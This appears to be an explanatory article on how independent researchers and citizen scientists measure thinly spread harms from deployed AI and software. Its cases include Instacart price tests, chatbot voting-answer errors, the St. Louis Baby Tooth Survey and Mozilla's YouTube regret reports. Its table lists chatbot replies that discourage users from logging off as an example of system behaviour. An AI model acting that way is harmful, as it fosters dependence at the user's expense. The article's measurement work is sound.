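# Independent public measurement of diffuse harms from deployed AI

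## Why thinly spread harms go uncounted

A diffuse harm is small, rare or hard to notice for each person but large when summed over a population. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now set prices, answer questions and provide company for so many people that a fault too slight for any one of them to complain about can add up to a great deal of lost money, bad information or distress. The companies that run these systems hold most of the records needed to measure the total. In independent measurement, people who do not make, sell or run a system, such as academics, journalists or nonprofit staff, design the study and publish the result. When members of the public collect, supply or analyse the data, the work is citizen science, which has been used for much longer to study pollution and illness than to study software.

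Groceries offer a simple example. Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022 and began letting retailers test different prices on different shoppers. It told retailers on its website that shoppers do not know they are in an experiment, and that prices change "only by a small margin; it's negligible." In September 2025, three American advocacy and journalism groups, including Groundwork Collaborative, asked volunteers to fill identical carts at the same moment. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that a dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket cost some volunteers $3.99 and others as much as $4.79. Basket totals differed by about 7% on average. Groundwork Collaborative applied that 7% to Instacart's own estimate of what a family of four spends on groceries, $17,424 a year, and calculated a possible difference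 of about $1,200 a year.

That figure is best read as an upper bound, because it compares a family that always gets the highest price with one that always gets the lowest. Instacart says it assigned prices at random, according to Fortune (2025). If each order gets a new random price, most families will pay close to the average over a year. A one-day test cannot show whether the same households keep getting the high price.

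An occasional wrong answer is harder to notice than a price, because the recipient has nothing to compare it with. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of the October answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. A voter who trusts a wrong registration deadline may discover the mistake only at the polling place, and may well blame herself.

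Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to count, since it may involve no distinct event. If someone talks to a chatbot most evenings and sees friends a little less each month, there is no single moment when the harm happens. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares such slow harms to those from low doses of industrial chemicals, because both build up with exposure, both affect some people and not others, and nobody can tell afterwards which individuals were hurt. Toxicologists have argued for decades over whether risk stays proportional to dose at very low doses or disappears below some threshold, and the choice of assumption can change an estimate of total harm by orders of magnitude. The same uncertainty applies to chatbots, so ten minutes of use a day across ten million people may do a lot of harm or none.

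### Four things a study may measure

In public arguments about AI harm, people often mix up four quantities that require different kinds of evidence. Exposure is contact with the possible cause, whether or not harm follows. System behaviour is what the product does. Individual injury is the resulting harm to a particular person, and population effect is the change in a whole society.

| | Overcharge | Wrong voting answer | Emotional dependence |
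|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Orders on a platform that tests prices | Voters who ask a chatbot how to vote | Hours of conversation |
| System behaviour | Different prices for identical carts | Share of answers with errors | Replies that discourage logging off |
| Individual injury | Extra dollars one household pays | A missed deadline, a lost vote | Lost sleep, lost friendships |
| Population effect | Total overpayment, or a change in food prices | A change in turnout | A change in rates of loneliness |

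Exposure and behaviour are easier to measure than injury, and most of the numbers in circulation concern them. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, puts daily users at roughly 25% of adults. These figures measure exposure, while the 13.9% measures behaviour. States United's *AI and Elections* describes injuries that could follow, including a late registration, an incomplete application, and a trip to the wrong polling location. But a test that sends questions to chatbots involves no voters, so it cannot count lost votes. To estimate lost votes from wrong answers, a researcher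 also needs to know how many people asked, how many believed the answer, how many checked it elsewhere, and how many would have voted anyway.

Adding up individual injuries does not simply give the effect on a population. Social media researchers have struggled with this problem for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature in which observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials yield small, conflicting or null results. Part of the reason may be that trials compare people within the same society. If researchers pay half of their participants to leave a platform, both halves still live among friends, newspapers and politicians it has influenced, so any effect that reaches everybody cancels out of the comparison.

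### What one person can see, and what a sample can

Suppose a product seriously harms 1 in 1,000 users. On a service with 100 million users, that is 100,000 people. Yet a user who knows 150 other users has an 86% chance of knowing none of the people harmed. A researcher who randomly samples 1,000 users still has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of finding no cases. The researcher would need to sample about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of finding even one, and a single case would not be enough to establish a pattern.

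This arithmetic assumes that a case is recognisable on sight. Often the harm is an ordinary problem that the product makes slightly more common. Say that 1.0% of people develop some problem in a year anyway, and that among users of a product the figure is 1.1%. To detect the difference, a researcher compares a group of users with a group of non-users, and the usual formula for the size of each group is

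n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 holds false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real (the power). With 1.0% and 1.1% the answer is about 163,000 people in each group. Had the product doubled the problem to 2.0%, about 2,300 in each would do. The gap between the rates enters the formula squared, which is why small effects cost so much: halve the gap and the required sample roughly quadruples.

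The people affected are no better able to tell whether the product harmed them. Among a million users at the higher rate, 11,000 have the problem. The product caused it in 1,000 of them, and the other 10,000 would have had it anyway. Without further evidence, any one of the 11,000 can say only that there is about a 9% chance the product was responsible. That would not be enough in a civil court that requires a cause to be more likely than not, and few people would sue over it.

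Both calculations need a comparison group, meaning people or cases that resemble the exposed ones except for the exposure. In the Instacart test, the volunteers served as one another's comparison because they priced the same items from the same store at the same time. Tests of AI answers often lack such a group. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from a standard set of factual questions. The AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google changed the underlying model. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, the study does not address whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. The 9% error rate in February would be an improvement if people would have made more errors using those results.

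The same test led to a headline about tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The weak point in that figure is the denominator, the number of people, uses or decisions among which the harmful cases occurred. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. But this calculation assumes that benchmark questions are typical of what people type and that every search produces an AI Overview. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes that not every search does. Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes," according to The Decoder. The hourly total is much less reliable than the 91% result, which may be sound for the benchmark questions.

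Counts with no denominator at all are worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rise in recorded AI incidents combines changes in how readily people report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use does harm. If complaints double while use triples, and people report harms as readily as before, the risk per use has fallen by a third. Public incident databases draw mostly on news stories, so they also under-record slow harms.

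Random sampling, in which every member of a population has a known chance of selection, lets researchers generalize from a few thousand people to a whole country. Most citizen projects cannot afford it and rely on volunteers, who may be more or less likely than other people to have been harmed. If a chatbot harms 1% of its users, and those users are five times as likely as the rest to volunteer, nearly 5% of participants will report harm, whether 200 people take part or 200,000. The bias can also run the other way if the people most deeply affected are the least inclined to fill in a form.

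How much self-selection matters depends on the claim. Groundwork Collaborative could use submissions from 193 of the 437 people who sent in Instacart prices. Many were Consumer Reports members who had joined an earlier project, all were able to join a video call and take screenshots, and the researchers say that the pool does not represent the United States. Self-selection hardly affects the finding that Instacart offered one item at several prices at once, because two honest volunteers would be enough to show it. But it matters a great deal for estimating what the average American household overpays, as does the choice of five stores.

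Researchers who test chatbots face the same problem, but with questions instead of people. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is more than twice the October figure for voting logistics. Both figures may be right, since the researchers asked different questions of different products. Within the October study, Claude erred on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. A voter's risk therefore depends on which product she uses, and a pooled average hides that difference.

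### Why nobody pays for the count

A study with 163,000 people in each group is expensive, and the people who would gain from it have little reason to fund it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a shared goal, even when they all agree on it, unless someone compels them or separately rewards those who take part. Each member knows that a single contribution makes no noticeable difference and that the benefit will arrive anyway if the others succeed. This contradicted the common assumption among scholars of his day that people with a shared interest will act on it much as one person acts on a private interest. Small groups can still act, because each member's share of the gain may be worth the effort. Olson ended the book with the groups that "suffer in silence,"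 including consumers and taxpayers.

If a pricing system takes an extra $5 a year from each of 10 million households, the loss is $50 million, and a $200,000 study that stopped it would repay its cost 250 times over in the first year. But no single household would sensibly spend more than $5 on the study. Diffuse harm also adds a difficulty that Olson did not need to consider, since his consumers at least know that they are consumers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that personalised products hide harm from the people who suffer it, so a shopper who cannot see anyone else's price does not know that she has a grievance to share.

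The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few or on many, a scheme that Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out in four boxes. Wilson used the term client politics for cases where a few gain and many each bear a small cost, and in these the few usually get their way. A rule against a diffuse harm does the reverse, spreading its benefits over millions of people and concentrating its costs on a handful of firms that are already organised and certain to notice. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a rule tends to pass only when somebody takes up the cause of people who have not asked for help.

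Money shapes the research as well as the lobbying. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that civil-society groups think would be broadly beneficial but that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored." They argue that elites set the agenda for both public and private funders, and that as research grows more expensive, it leans towards what those elites assume and need. In one of their cases, regulators in the United States and Canada examined industrial chemicals made with chlorine one at a time and restricted those with proof of harm. Critics replied that there were tens of thousands of these chemicals, perhaps more, so nobody could ever finish examining them. Examining software case by case presents much the same difficulty, because companies update it daily and it behaves differently for each user.

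Frickel and colleagues call all this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree with one another, and some projects are cheap enough to do without a grant. They also warn that when scientists do carry out such work, the findings may be stigmatized and the scientists may lose standing. Companies sometimes have knowledge that the public lacks. Toxicologists at DuPont had evidence around 1961 that the compounds now known as forever chemicals harmed rats, and the company suppressed it. Likewise, an AI company that runs price experiments has the results.

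### When somebody does act

Olson's argument cannot by itself explain the Clean Air Act. Millions of people each gain a little from clean air and a few industries bear much of the cost, yet Congress passed a strict law in 1970 and a longer one in 1990. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist R. Shep Melnick called Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". Foundations paid for some of the early environmental groups, and members later sent small sums because they believed in the cause. Reporters wanted dramatic stories about misconduct. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, competed to propose stricter rules, and the resulting law required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars.

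The consumer advocate Ralph Nader is the model of Wilson's entrepreneur. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, the press spread the labels, and challengers used them at elections. After a few successes, the threat alone was enough to influence votes. Nader did this without organising consumers, which Melnick's sources regard as nearly impossible. Independent measurement can supply similar material for public pressure, sometimes with quick results. Instacart announced in December 2025, the month the price study appeared, that it would no longer support price tests on individual items.

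Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) holds that the internet has made it "ridiculously easy" for people with a common interest to find one another, and that Olson's analysis is therefore wrong. The internet does make organising easier, but it does less for the people at issue here, who do not know they have been overcharged.

Shocking events can draw public attention when statistics do not, but that attention goes to harms that resemble them. Ian Russell spent years trying to get technology companies to release data about the last months of his daughter Molly, who died at 14, and the case became a public matter in Britain. When someone gradually loses friends, there is no death for a coroner to investigate. Public attention also fades. Melnick cites Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that regulation begins in a brief burst of public anger and that the agency grows closer to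 the firms it oversees once the public loses interest. Reformers in the 1970s wrote deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into their statutes partly to prevent this, and Melnick thinks they largely succeeded.

The need for publicity makes honest measurement harder. "When the media pays attention, we win," one environmental lobbyist told the colloquium at which Melnick spoke, and Melnick observes that getting that attention often meant exaggerating risks and hiding the costs of control. A campaigner may do better with an upper estimate of $1,200 than with a careful average. Companies can cite every remaining uncertainty as a reason to wait, and slow research lets them keep doing so. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2025 article in Science by Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias describes the study of digital harms as stuck in a "failing cycle," too slow for governments to hold companies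 to account.

So a company may change its conduct in response to a campaign based on thin evidence but not in response to a careful study. Researchers have used field experiments to test whether monitoring by citizens changes conduct at all. Any attempt at public measurement raises two separate questions: whether it documented the harm, and whether the documentation changed anything.

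## Donated teeth: the St. Louis survey of nuclear fallout

Between 1958 and 1970, families in and around St. Louis, Missouri, gave about 320,000 of their children's baby teeth to a citizens' group measuring how much radioactive fallout was getting into people. The Baby Tooth Survey documented that exposure well. Its political effect is harder to establish, because the best-known account relies on results that did not exist until years after the event it describes.

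When the survey began, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent years testing nuclear weapons in the open air. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that rose high into the atmosphere and came down in rain and snow, often far from the test site. It passed from soil to grass to cows' milk, and then into children's bones and teeth, because the body treats strontium much like calcium. In bone, its radiation can reach the marrow. Each child's dose was small, and no parent could see it. If a child later developed leukaemia, nobody could tell whether fallout had caused it.

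Officials were already measuring fallout. In the secret Project Sunshine, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American bomb tests, collected more than 1,500 human samples. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that many came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and reported in 1958 that St. Louis had the most strontium-90. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, it added that a person who drank such milk for a lifetime would reach only about a quarter of the safe limit. That reassurance assumed that some level of exposure was safe, which many physicists disputed.

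### Why teeth

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in Nature that health agencies around the world collect milk teeth and measure their radioactivity. Samples of human bone were few and erratic because most came from autopsies, whereas every child sheds teeth. Kalckar opened the article "without expressing here any opinion concerning atomic weapons test programmes".

The crown of a tooth takes up minerals only while it forms, so it keeps a better record of the past than bone, which the body keeps breaking down and rebuilding. Harold Rosenthal, the Washington University chemist who measured the survey's teeth, reports in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that an incisor forms about 32% of its crown before birth and a second molar 5%. Baby teeth complete their crowns in less than a year, so a child's date of birth shows,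 to within months, when the strontium went in. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 28 years, so most of it is still there when the tooth falls out.

Rosenthal related the strontium-90 in a bottle-fed child's tooth to the strontium-90 in local milk, both per gram of calcium:

tooth = milk × (X × 1.6 × 0.18 + Y × 1.0 × 0.8)

X and Y are the shares of the crown that form before and after birth. The factors 1.6 and 1.0 convert the level in milk to the level in the whole diet, for a pregnant woman and a bottle-fed baby respectively. The factors 0.18 and 0.8 allow for the body's preference for calcium over strontium, which is much weaker in infants. The bracket comes to 0.64 for an incisor and 0.77 for a second molar, and the measured values were 0.63 and 0.77. This agreement is slightly less impressive because Rosenthal chose 0.8 as a value between other researchers' estimates. Still, tooth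 levels rose in proportion to milk levels, so either measurement could be used to check the other.

Children lose their incisors at about seven, so the teeth that fell out in 1958 showed what babies had absorbed around 1951. The collection was urgent because those teeth were the last record of the years before the hydrogen bomb, and most families were throwing them away.

### Collecting the teeth

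The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information (CNI) took up Kalckar's idea in December 1958. Scientists at Washington University, including the biologist Barry Commoner, had helped found the committee that spring. Its 185 charter members included 93 women and 36 doctors, according to the historian Luke Ritter's entry in the Missouri Encyclopedia. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey, and a committee of women volunteers organised the collection.

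Schools, libraries and drugstores handed out forms, and children's television programmes asked for teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet published at the time by the Committee for Nuclear Information, reports that the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week in the spring of 1960 and that 10,000 teeth arrived in a month. Some children minded losing the tooth fairy's money, and one wrote, "that will be fifty cents, keep the teeth". Each donor received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

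The form doubled as a file card. It gave the child's date of birth and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed, and volunteers telephoned parents for anything missing. They clipped each card to a numbered envelope containing the tooth and sent the envelopes in boxes to volunteer dentists, who noted the type of tooth, the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The work was uneven, and one dentist complained that the cards in three boxes were bent, backward and upside down.

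A single baby tooth contains too little strontium-90 to measure easily, so the chemists ground up batches of teeth of the same type from children of the same age, area and feeding history. Rytömaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* reports 73 samples from 2,662 teeth, pooled by a similar method. Because the teeth were pooled, CNI could tell a parent the average for children born in a given half-year, but not how much strontium-90 was in her own child's teeth.

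Washington University's dental school won a five-year grant of $197,454 from the Public Health Service to set up a laboratory. Ritter writes that the laboratory did not begin work until 1961, and CNI sent the batches for its first results to Isotopes Incorporated, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. With the grant, one part of the federal government was paying for an outside check on the activities of another, which is one way to get around the funding problem that Frickel and colleagues describe in their account of undone science.

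The donors were self-selected, like the volunteers in the Instacart test, but here that probably mattered little. Parents didn't know how much strontium was in their children's teeth, so families with more of it had no greater reason to donate. People who donate browsing records or pay statements today, by contrast, have some idea what those contain. Geography was the bigger limit. Among children born in 1957, Rosenthal found an average of 1.53 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in incisors from California, 2.79 in St. Louis, and 3.43 in east Texas and New Orleans. (A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or about two radioactive decays a minute.) The St. Louis teeth gave a good estimate for St. Louis, but a national average would have required teeth from many more places.

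### The findings in order

The first results appeared in *Science* in November 1961. In *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, Reiss (1961) reported on 20,439 teeth that the survey collected in 1959 and 1960. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 held 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and those from children born in the second half of 1954 held 0.588, about three times as much. Reiss also found that teeth and bones that develop in the same conditions take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be measured in place of bones.

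In April 1963, again in Science, Rosenthal and colleagues extended the series to children born in 1957. Rytömaa summarises the two papers as a rise from 0.18 for births in 1949 to 2.56 for births in 1957, a factor of 14. Alvarez and Mangano give a factor of seven between 1951 and 1957, perhaps because they are comparing different groups of teeth. Multiples are an unreliable way to report these data because the starting level was close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes the multiple.

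Later publications reported larger increases. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health cites a 1966 paper for a more than 30-fold rise between children born in 1947 and those born in 1958. According to Alvarez and Mangano, the first comparison to include children born in 1963 dates from 1969. Rosenthal eventually put the peak, in late 1963 and early 1964, at 10.6 picocuries in incisors and 14.6 in second molars.

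| Rise in strontium-90 | Birth years compared | Published |
|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold | 1951 and 1954 | November 1961 |
| About 14-fold | 1949 and 1957 | April 1963 |
| More than 30-fold | 1947 and 1958 | 1966 |
| 20- to 80-fold | 1950 and 1963 | 1969 |

Other scientists had good reasons to believe the figures. The figures came from professional laboratories, appeared in a leading journal, agreed with measurements of bone, and tracked the levels in milk that the government itself published. Later work abroad supported them. In Helsinki, Rytömaa found about 2.6 picocuries in the teeth of children born from 1958 to 1960, when the main nuclear powers had suspended testing, and 6.8 in those born in 1963, after testing had resumed.

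CNI's public stance also helped, because it never took an official position for or against testing, although many of its members were outspoken opponents, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. Its stated aim, quoted in *From Alamogordo to the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* by the physicist and CNI member Michael Friedlander, was to collect and distribute the information the public needed to understand nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Commoner himself had helped the chemist Linus Pauling draft a petition against testing in 1957, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. A month later he wrote to Pauling about starting a group that would publish the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves". In *Barry Commoner and the Science of Survival*, Egan traces the same conviction, that scientists owe citizens information they can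 use in public debate, through the rest of Commoner's career.

Alvarez and Mangano describe the survey as deliberately combining research with a political movement. This is compatible with CNI's official neutrality, because its leaders could want the tests to end and still keep that demand out of the survey. A school superintendent or a scout leader could hand out tooth forms without appearing to take a side in the Cold War, and the mayor probably would not have proclaimed a week for a campaign against American weapons.

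### What Kennedy and the Senate had seen

In the popular version, the survey found that children born in 1963 had fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, and President Kennedy saw the result and signed the treaty that ended atmospheric tests. The UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (2021) gives this account, and The Washington Spectator says the fifty-fold finding reached Kennedy's desk.

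The dates rule this out, because Kennedy died in November 1963, when children born that year were still growing those teeth, and most would not lose them until about 1970. Rytömaa, who submitted the Helsinki paper in December 1970, knew of no published values for children born in 1963 or later.

Kennedy could have seen the threefold rise reported in 1961 and, in his last months, the figures for births up to 1957. Alvarez and Mangano say that the survey's results went to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with Kennedy. Reiss's son remembers the president telephoning in the spring of 1962 and asking to speak to his mother. The timing fits the 1961 paper, but this is a family memory, and a call would show that Kennedy was interested, not that the survey changed his mind. The History News Network says he was "already seeking" a test ban. In his July 1963 speech on the treaty,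 he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He was certainly concerned about fallout, but he had many other sources of information about it.

Ritter also mentions a 1963 announcement that children's uptake had risen thirty-fold since 1951. Thirty times Reiss's 1951 level would be about 5.6 picocuries, but incisors from children born in 1958, who were barely old enough to be losing teeth in 1963, held about 3.5. The announcement therefore probably relied on estimates from milk or bone.

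The government had more recent data of its own. As early as November 1954, an AEC official told colleagues that strontium-90 had increased in New York's milk. In June 1963 Congress held three days of hearings on fallout, and the published record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963), includes an approximately 130-page review of radioactive substances in food. That same month, strontium-90 in St. Louis milk peaked at 38 picocuries per gram of calcium. Officials could measure current contamination from milk, while the newest published tooth data covered babies born in 1957.

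The survey is also said to have reached policymakers through Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and a professor of medicine. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, writes that Reiss presented the tooth results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But the statement that carries his name, by Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), which CNI prepared for a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 21 August 1963, deals instead with iodine-131 near the Nevada test site. Iodine-131 is a short-lived radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. The AEC had taken radiation readings around the site and judged them by the dose to a person standing outdoors. CNI used the same readings to follow the fallout from pasture to cow to child. It calculated that a reading at the AEC's safety limit could correspond to a thyroid dose of 175 to 1,200 rads for a small child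 who drank fresh local milk, compared with a yearly limit of 30 rads for radiation workers.

The statement was an impressive independent analysis, but it is hard to credit with the treaty. It called for better monitoring and medical follow-up and warned that at least seven underground tests, a kind the treaty would still allow, had also leaked fallout. It did mention that CNI had testified earlier about worldwide fallout. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) records separate hearings on the treaty between 12 and 27 August, so Reiss may also have spoken about teeth elsewhere that month. But the three governments had signed on 5 August, so anything he said that month could affect only the Senate's consent.

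The Senate gave that consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). Approval needed two-thirds of the 99 votes, or 66, so 15 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Commoner credited the public, recalling that parents had besieged the Senate with letters and that senators were impressed because the writers "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. He was an organiser praising his own side's work, and he gave no count of the letters. But the influence he described is plausible, because the survey had sent its forms to almost every household with children in Greater St. Louis, and parents could learn what strontium-90 was from the form without waiting for any result.

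Historians spread the credit more widely. Ritter says only that the 1963 announcement "preceded" the treaty, and he credits local activists with an important part in the pressure on Washington. He also thinks the survey and other activism probably contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing. The survey's data could not have contributed, because the pause began in 1958 and Reiss published nothing until 1961.

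In *Political Fallout*, Higuchi places community surveys within a struggle over risk that ran from Japan, where an American test contaminated the crew of a tuna boat in 1954, to Wales and Minnesota. Local scientists and citizens checked their own food and drink, found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and forced officials to admit that their assurances lacked a sufficient scientific basis. Public trust fell. Meanwhile, American and Soviet scientists learned to test underground, which let governments stop most of the fallout without giving up their weapons programmes. Higuchi argues that the loss of trust and the new technique together paved the way for the treaty. The tooth survey played no part in the development of underground testing, without which Kennedy would have faced a much harder choice.

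### A measure of exposure

The survey showed that strontium-90 had entered children's bodies and roughly when, but not that any child had become ill. In the early 1970s Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects to expect from the strontium-90 still in milk were unknown. Yvonne Logan, who ran the survey after Reiss, said the group had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years. Nobody did, because single teeth were too difficult to measure accurately. The collection stopped in 1970 when the grants ended.

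In 2001 staff at Washington University found nearly 100,000 untested teeth in storage near St. Louis, still attached to their cards. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a nonprofit group directed by Joseph Mangano that mainly studies nuclear power plants. Researchers could use the cards to trace donors, who were by then middle-aged. In 2011 Mangano and a colleague, Janette Sherman, compared incisors from 20 men who had died of cancer by age 50 with incisors from 40 men who had reached that age without major health problems. All the men were born between 1958 and 1960 and had been bottle-fed. The men who died of cancer had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth, a statistically significant difference.

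Twenty deaths are a very small sample for a claim about a whole generation. The comparison also depends on measuring small amounts of tooth, which the original chemists had avoided by pooling teeth, and the two groups may have differed in diet, smoking or many other ways besides strontium. The comparison does not give a cancer rate, because the researchers chose the men by whether they had died. Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge that nobody has tried to replicate the work, and Mangano called it "not yet conclusive".

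Estimates of the national toll come from models of radiation dose instead, and they vary widely. The National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 15,000 cancer deaths among Americans from worldwide fallout, and the economist Keith Meyers estimated 395,000 to 695,000 excess deaths from the Nevada tests alone. The teeth may yet help to narrow that range. For now, their largest new use is a federally funded study of early exposure to heavy metals, which Marc Weisskopf at Harvard is conducting with about 1,000 of them.

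## Donated feeds, browsing records and pay statements

In data donation, people who use software give researchers records they already have, such as the posts an app showed them or what a delivery company paid them for each job. The families of St. Louis did something similar when they gave away teeth that already held a record of what their children had absorbed. A single feed reveals little, because its owner cannot tell whether a strange recommendation reached only her or millions of others. Researchers can find out by combining several thousand feeds in one table, which they can do without the company's help.

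### From many screens to one table

The usual tool is a browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser and that can read the pages they open. Each time a consenting participant loads the site under study, the extension copies the relevant items, such as which videos YouTube recommended and when. It replaces the participant's name with a code and sends the items to the researchers' server, where everyone's data goes into one table with a row for each item. The researchers then label the items by subject, by hand or with software, and count how many fall under each subject.

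The Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch kept less data than that from its Instagram extension. *Help us unveil the secrets of Instagram's algorithm* explains that volunteers agreed to follow three chosen accounts. At regular intervals, the extension opened each volunteer's feed in a new window and checked whether posts from those accounts appeared near the top. AlgorithmWatch kept a record of those posts and a scrambled list of the accounts each volunteer followed.

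Where people have a legal right to their own data, as in the European Union and Britain, researchers can use records requests instead of a browser extension. Each person asks the company for a copy of their data and passes it to the researchers, who merge the files. A request can return records from years earlier, whereas an extension records only from the day it is installed.

Either way, the table shows only what people received. To show that a company's system caused it, researchers need a comparison, and their choice of comparison has mattered more than the number of volunteers.

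### The videos people regretted

In 2020 the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, released an extension called RegretsReporter. Volunteers who regretted watching a YouTube video could click an icon to report it, and could also send the last few YouTube pages they had visited. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them, about 4%, filed a report. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. The videos they reported included election conspiracy theories, false claims about Covid-19, and a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*.

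The best-known result is that 71% of the regretted videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. That figure alone cannot show that recommendations cause regret. If 71% of all viewing began with a recommendation and every video were equally likely to be regretted, 71% of regrets would come from recommendations too. The real share of viewing may be close to that, since a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time, a figure Mozilla itself cites.

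A better test compares rates, and Mozilla needed data from the 35,718 volunteers who never reported anything to calculate them. The extension counted how many videos each person watched, without recording which ones, and Mozilla used those counts as the denominator. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube recommended to them and 9.6 of every 10,000 that they found by searching. Mozilla describes the first rate as 40% higher, although the published figures give about 45%. The difference is 4.3 videos in 10,000, so a person who watched ten recommended videos a day would regret one more video roughly every eight months than if they had found the videos by searching.

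The comparison rules out the simplest objection, that recommendations produce more regrets only because they produce more viewing. It does not address an objection that Hackett (2021) raised at the time in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, that people seldom regret what they went looking for. Someone who searches for a film about a stolen election and enjoys it files no report, even if the film's claims are false. Part of the gap therefore reflects how people feel about their own choices. To separate that part from any tendency of the recommendation system to pick worse videos, Mozilla would have needed to change the recommendations for some volunteers at random.

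The reports also missed a great deal. Research assistants at the University of Exeter watched about a third of the reported videos and judged that, under YouTube's own rules, 12.2% of them should not be on the site or should not be recommended. At the higher rate, that is about 1.7 videos in every 10,000 watched. YouTube's published estimate was that about 17 in every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules, ten times as many. Volunteers probably did not bother to report most of what they saw, or did not mind it, though Mozilla found it somewhat reassuring that its regret rate did not exceed YouTube's figure.

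Uneven reporting also complicates Mozilla's finding that regret was 60% more common in countries where English is not the main language (17.5 per 10,000 against 11.0). YouTube may enforce its rules less well in other languages, and it introduced some of its restrictions in English-speaking countries first. But Mozilla acknowledges that Brazilians and Germans may have been more willing to report videos.

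In a statement printed by TNW (2021), YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that viewing of "borderline" videos that comes from recommendations was now "significantly below 1%". This is consistent with Mozilla's rate of 0.14% for recommended videos. The two sides disagreed about whether such a percentage is small. YouTube says people watch a billion hours a day, and 0.1% of that is a million hours. Nobody outside YouTube can check its figure, because the company has not published its definition of "borderline".

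### Do the buttons work?

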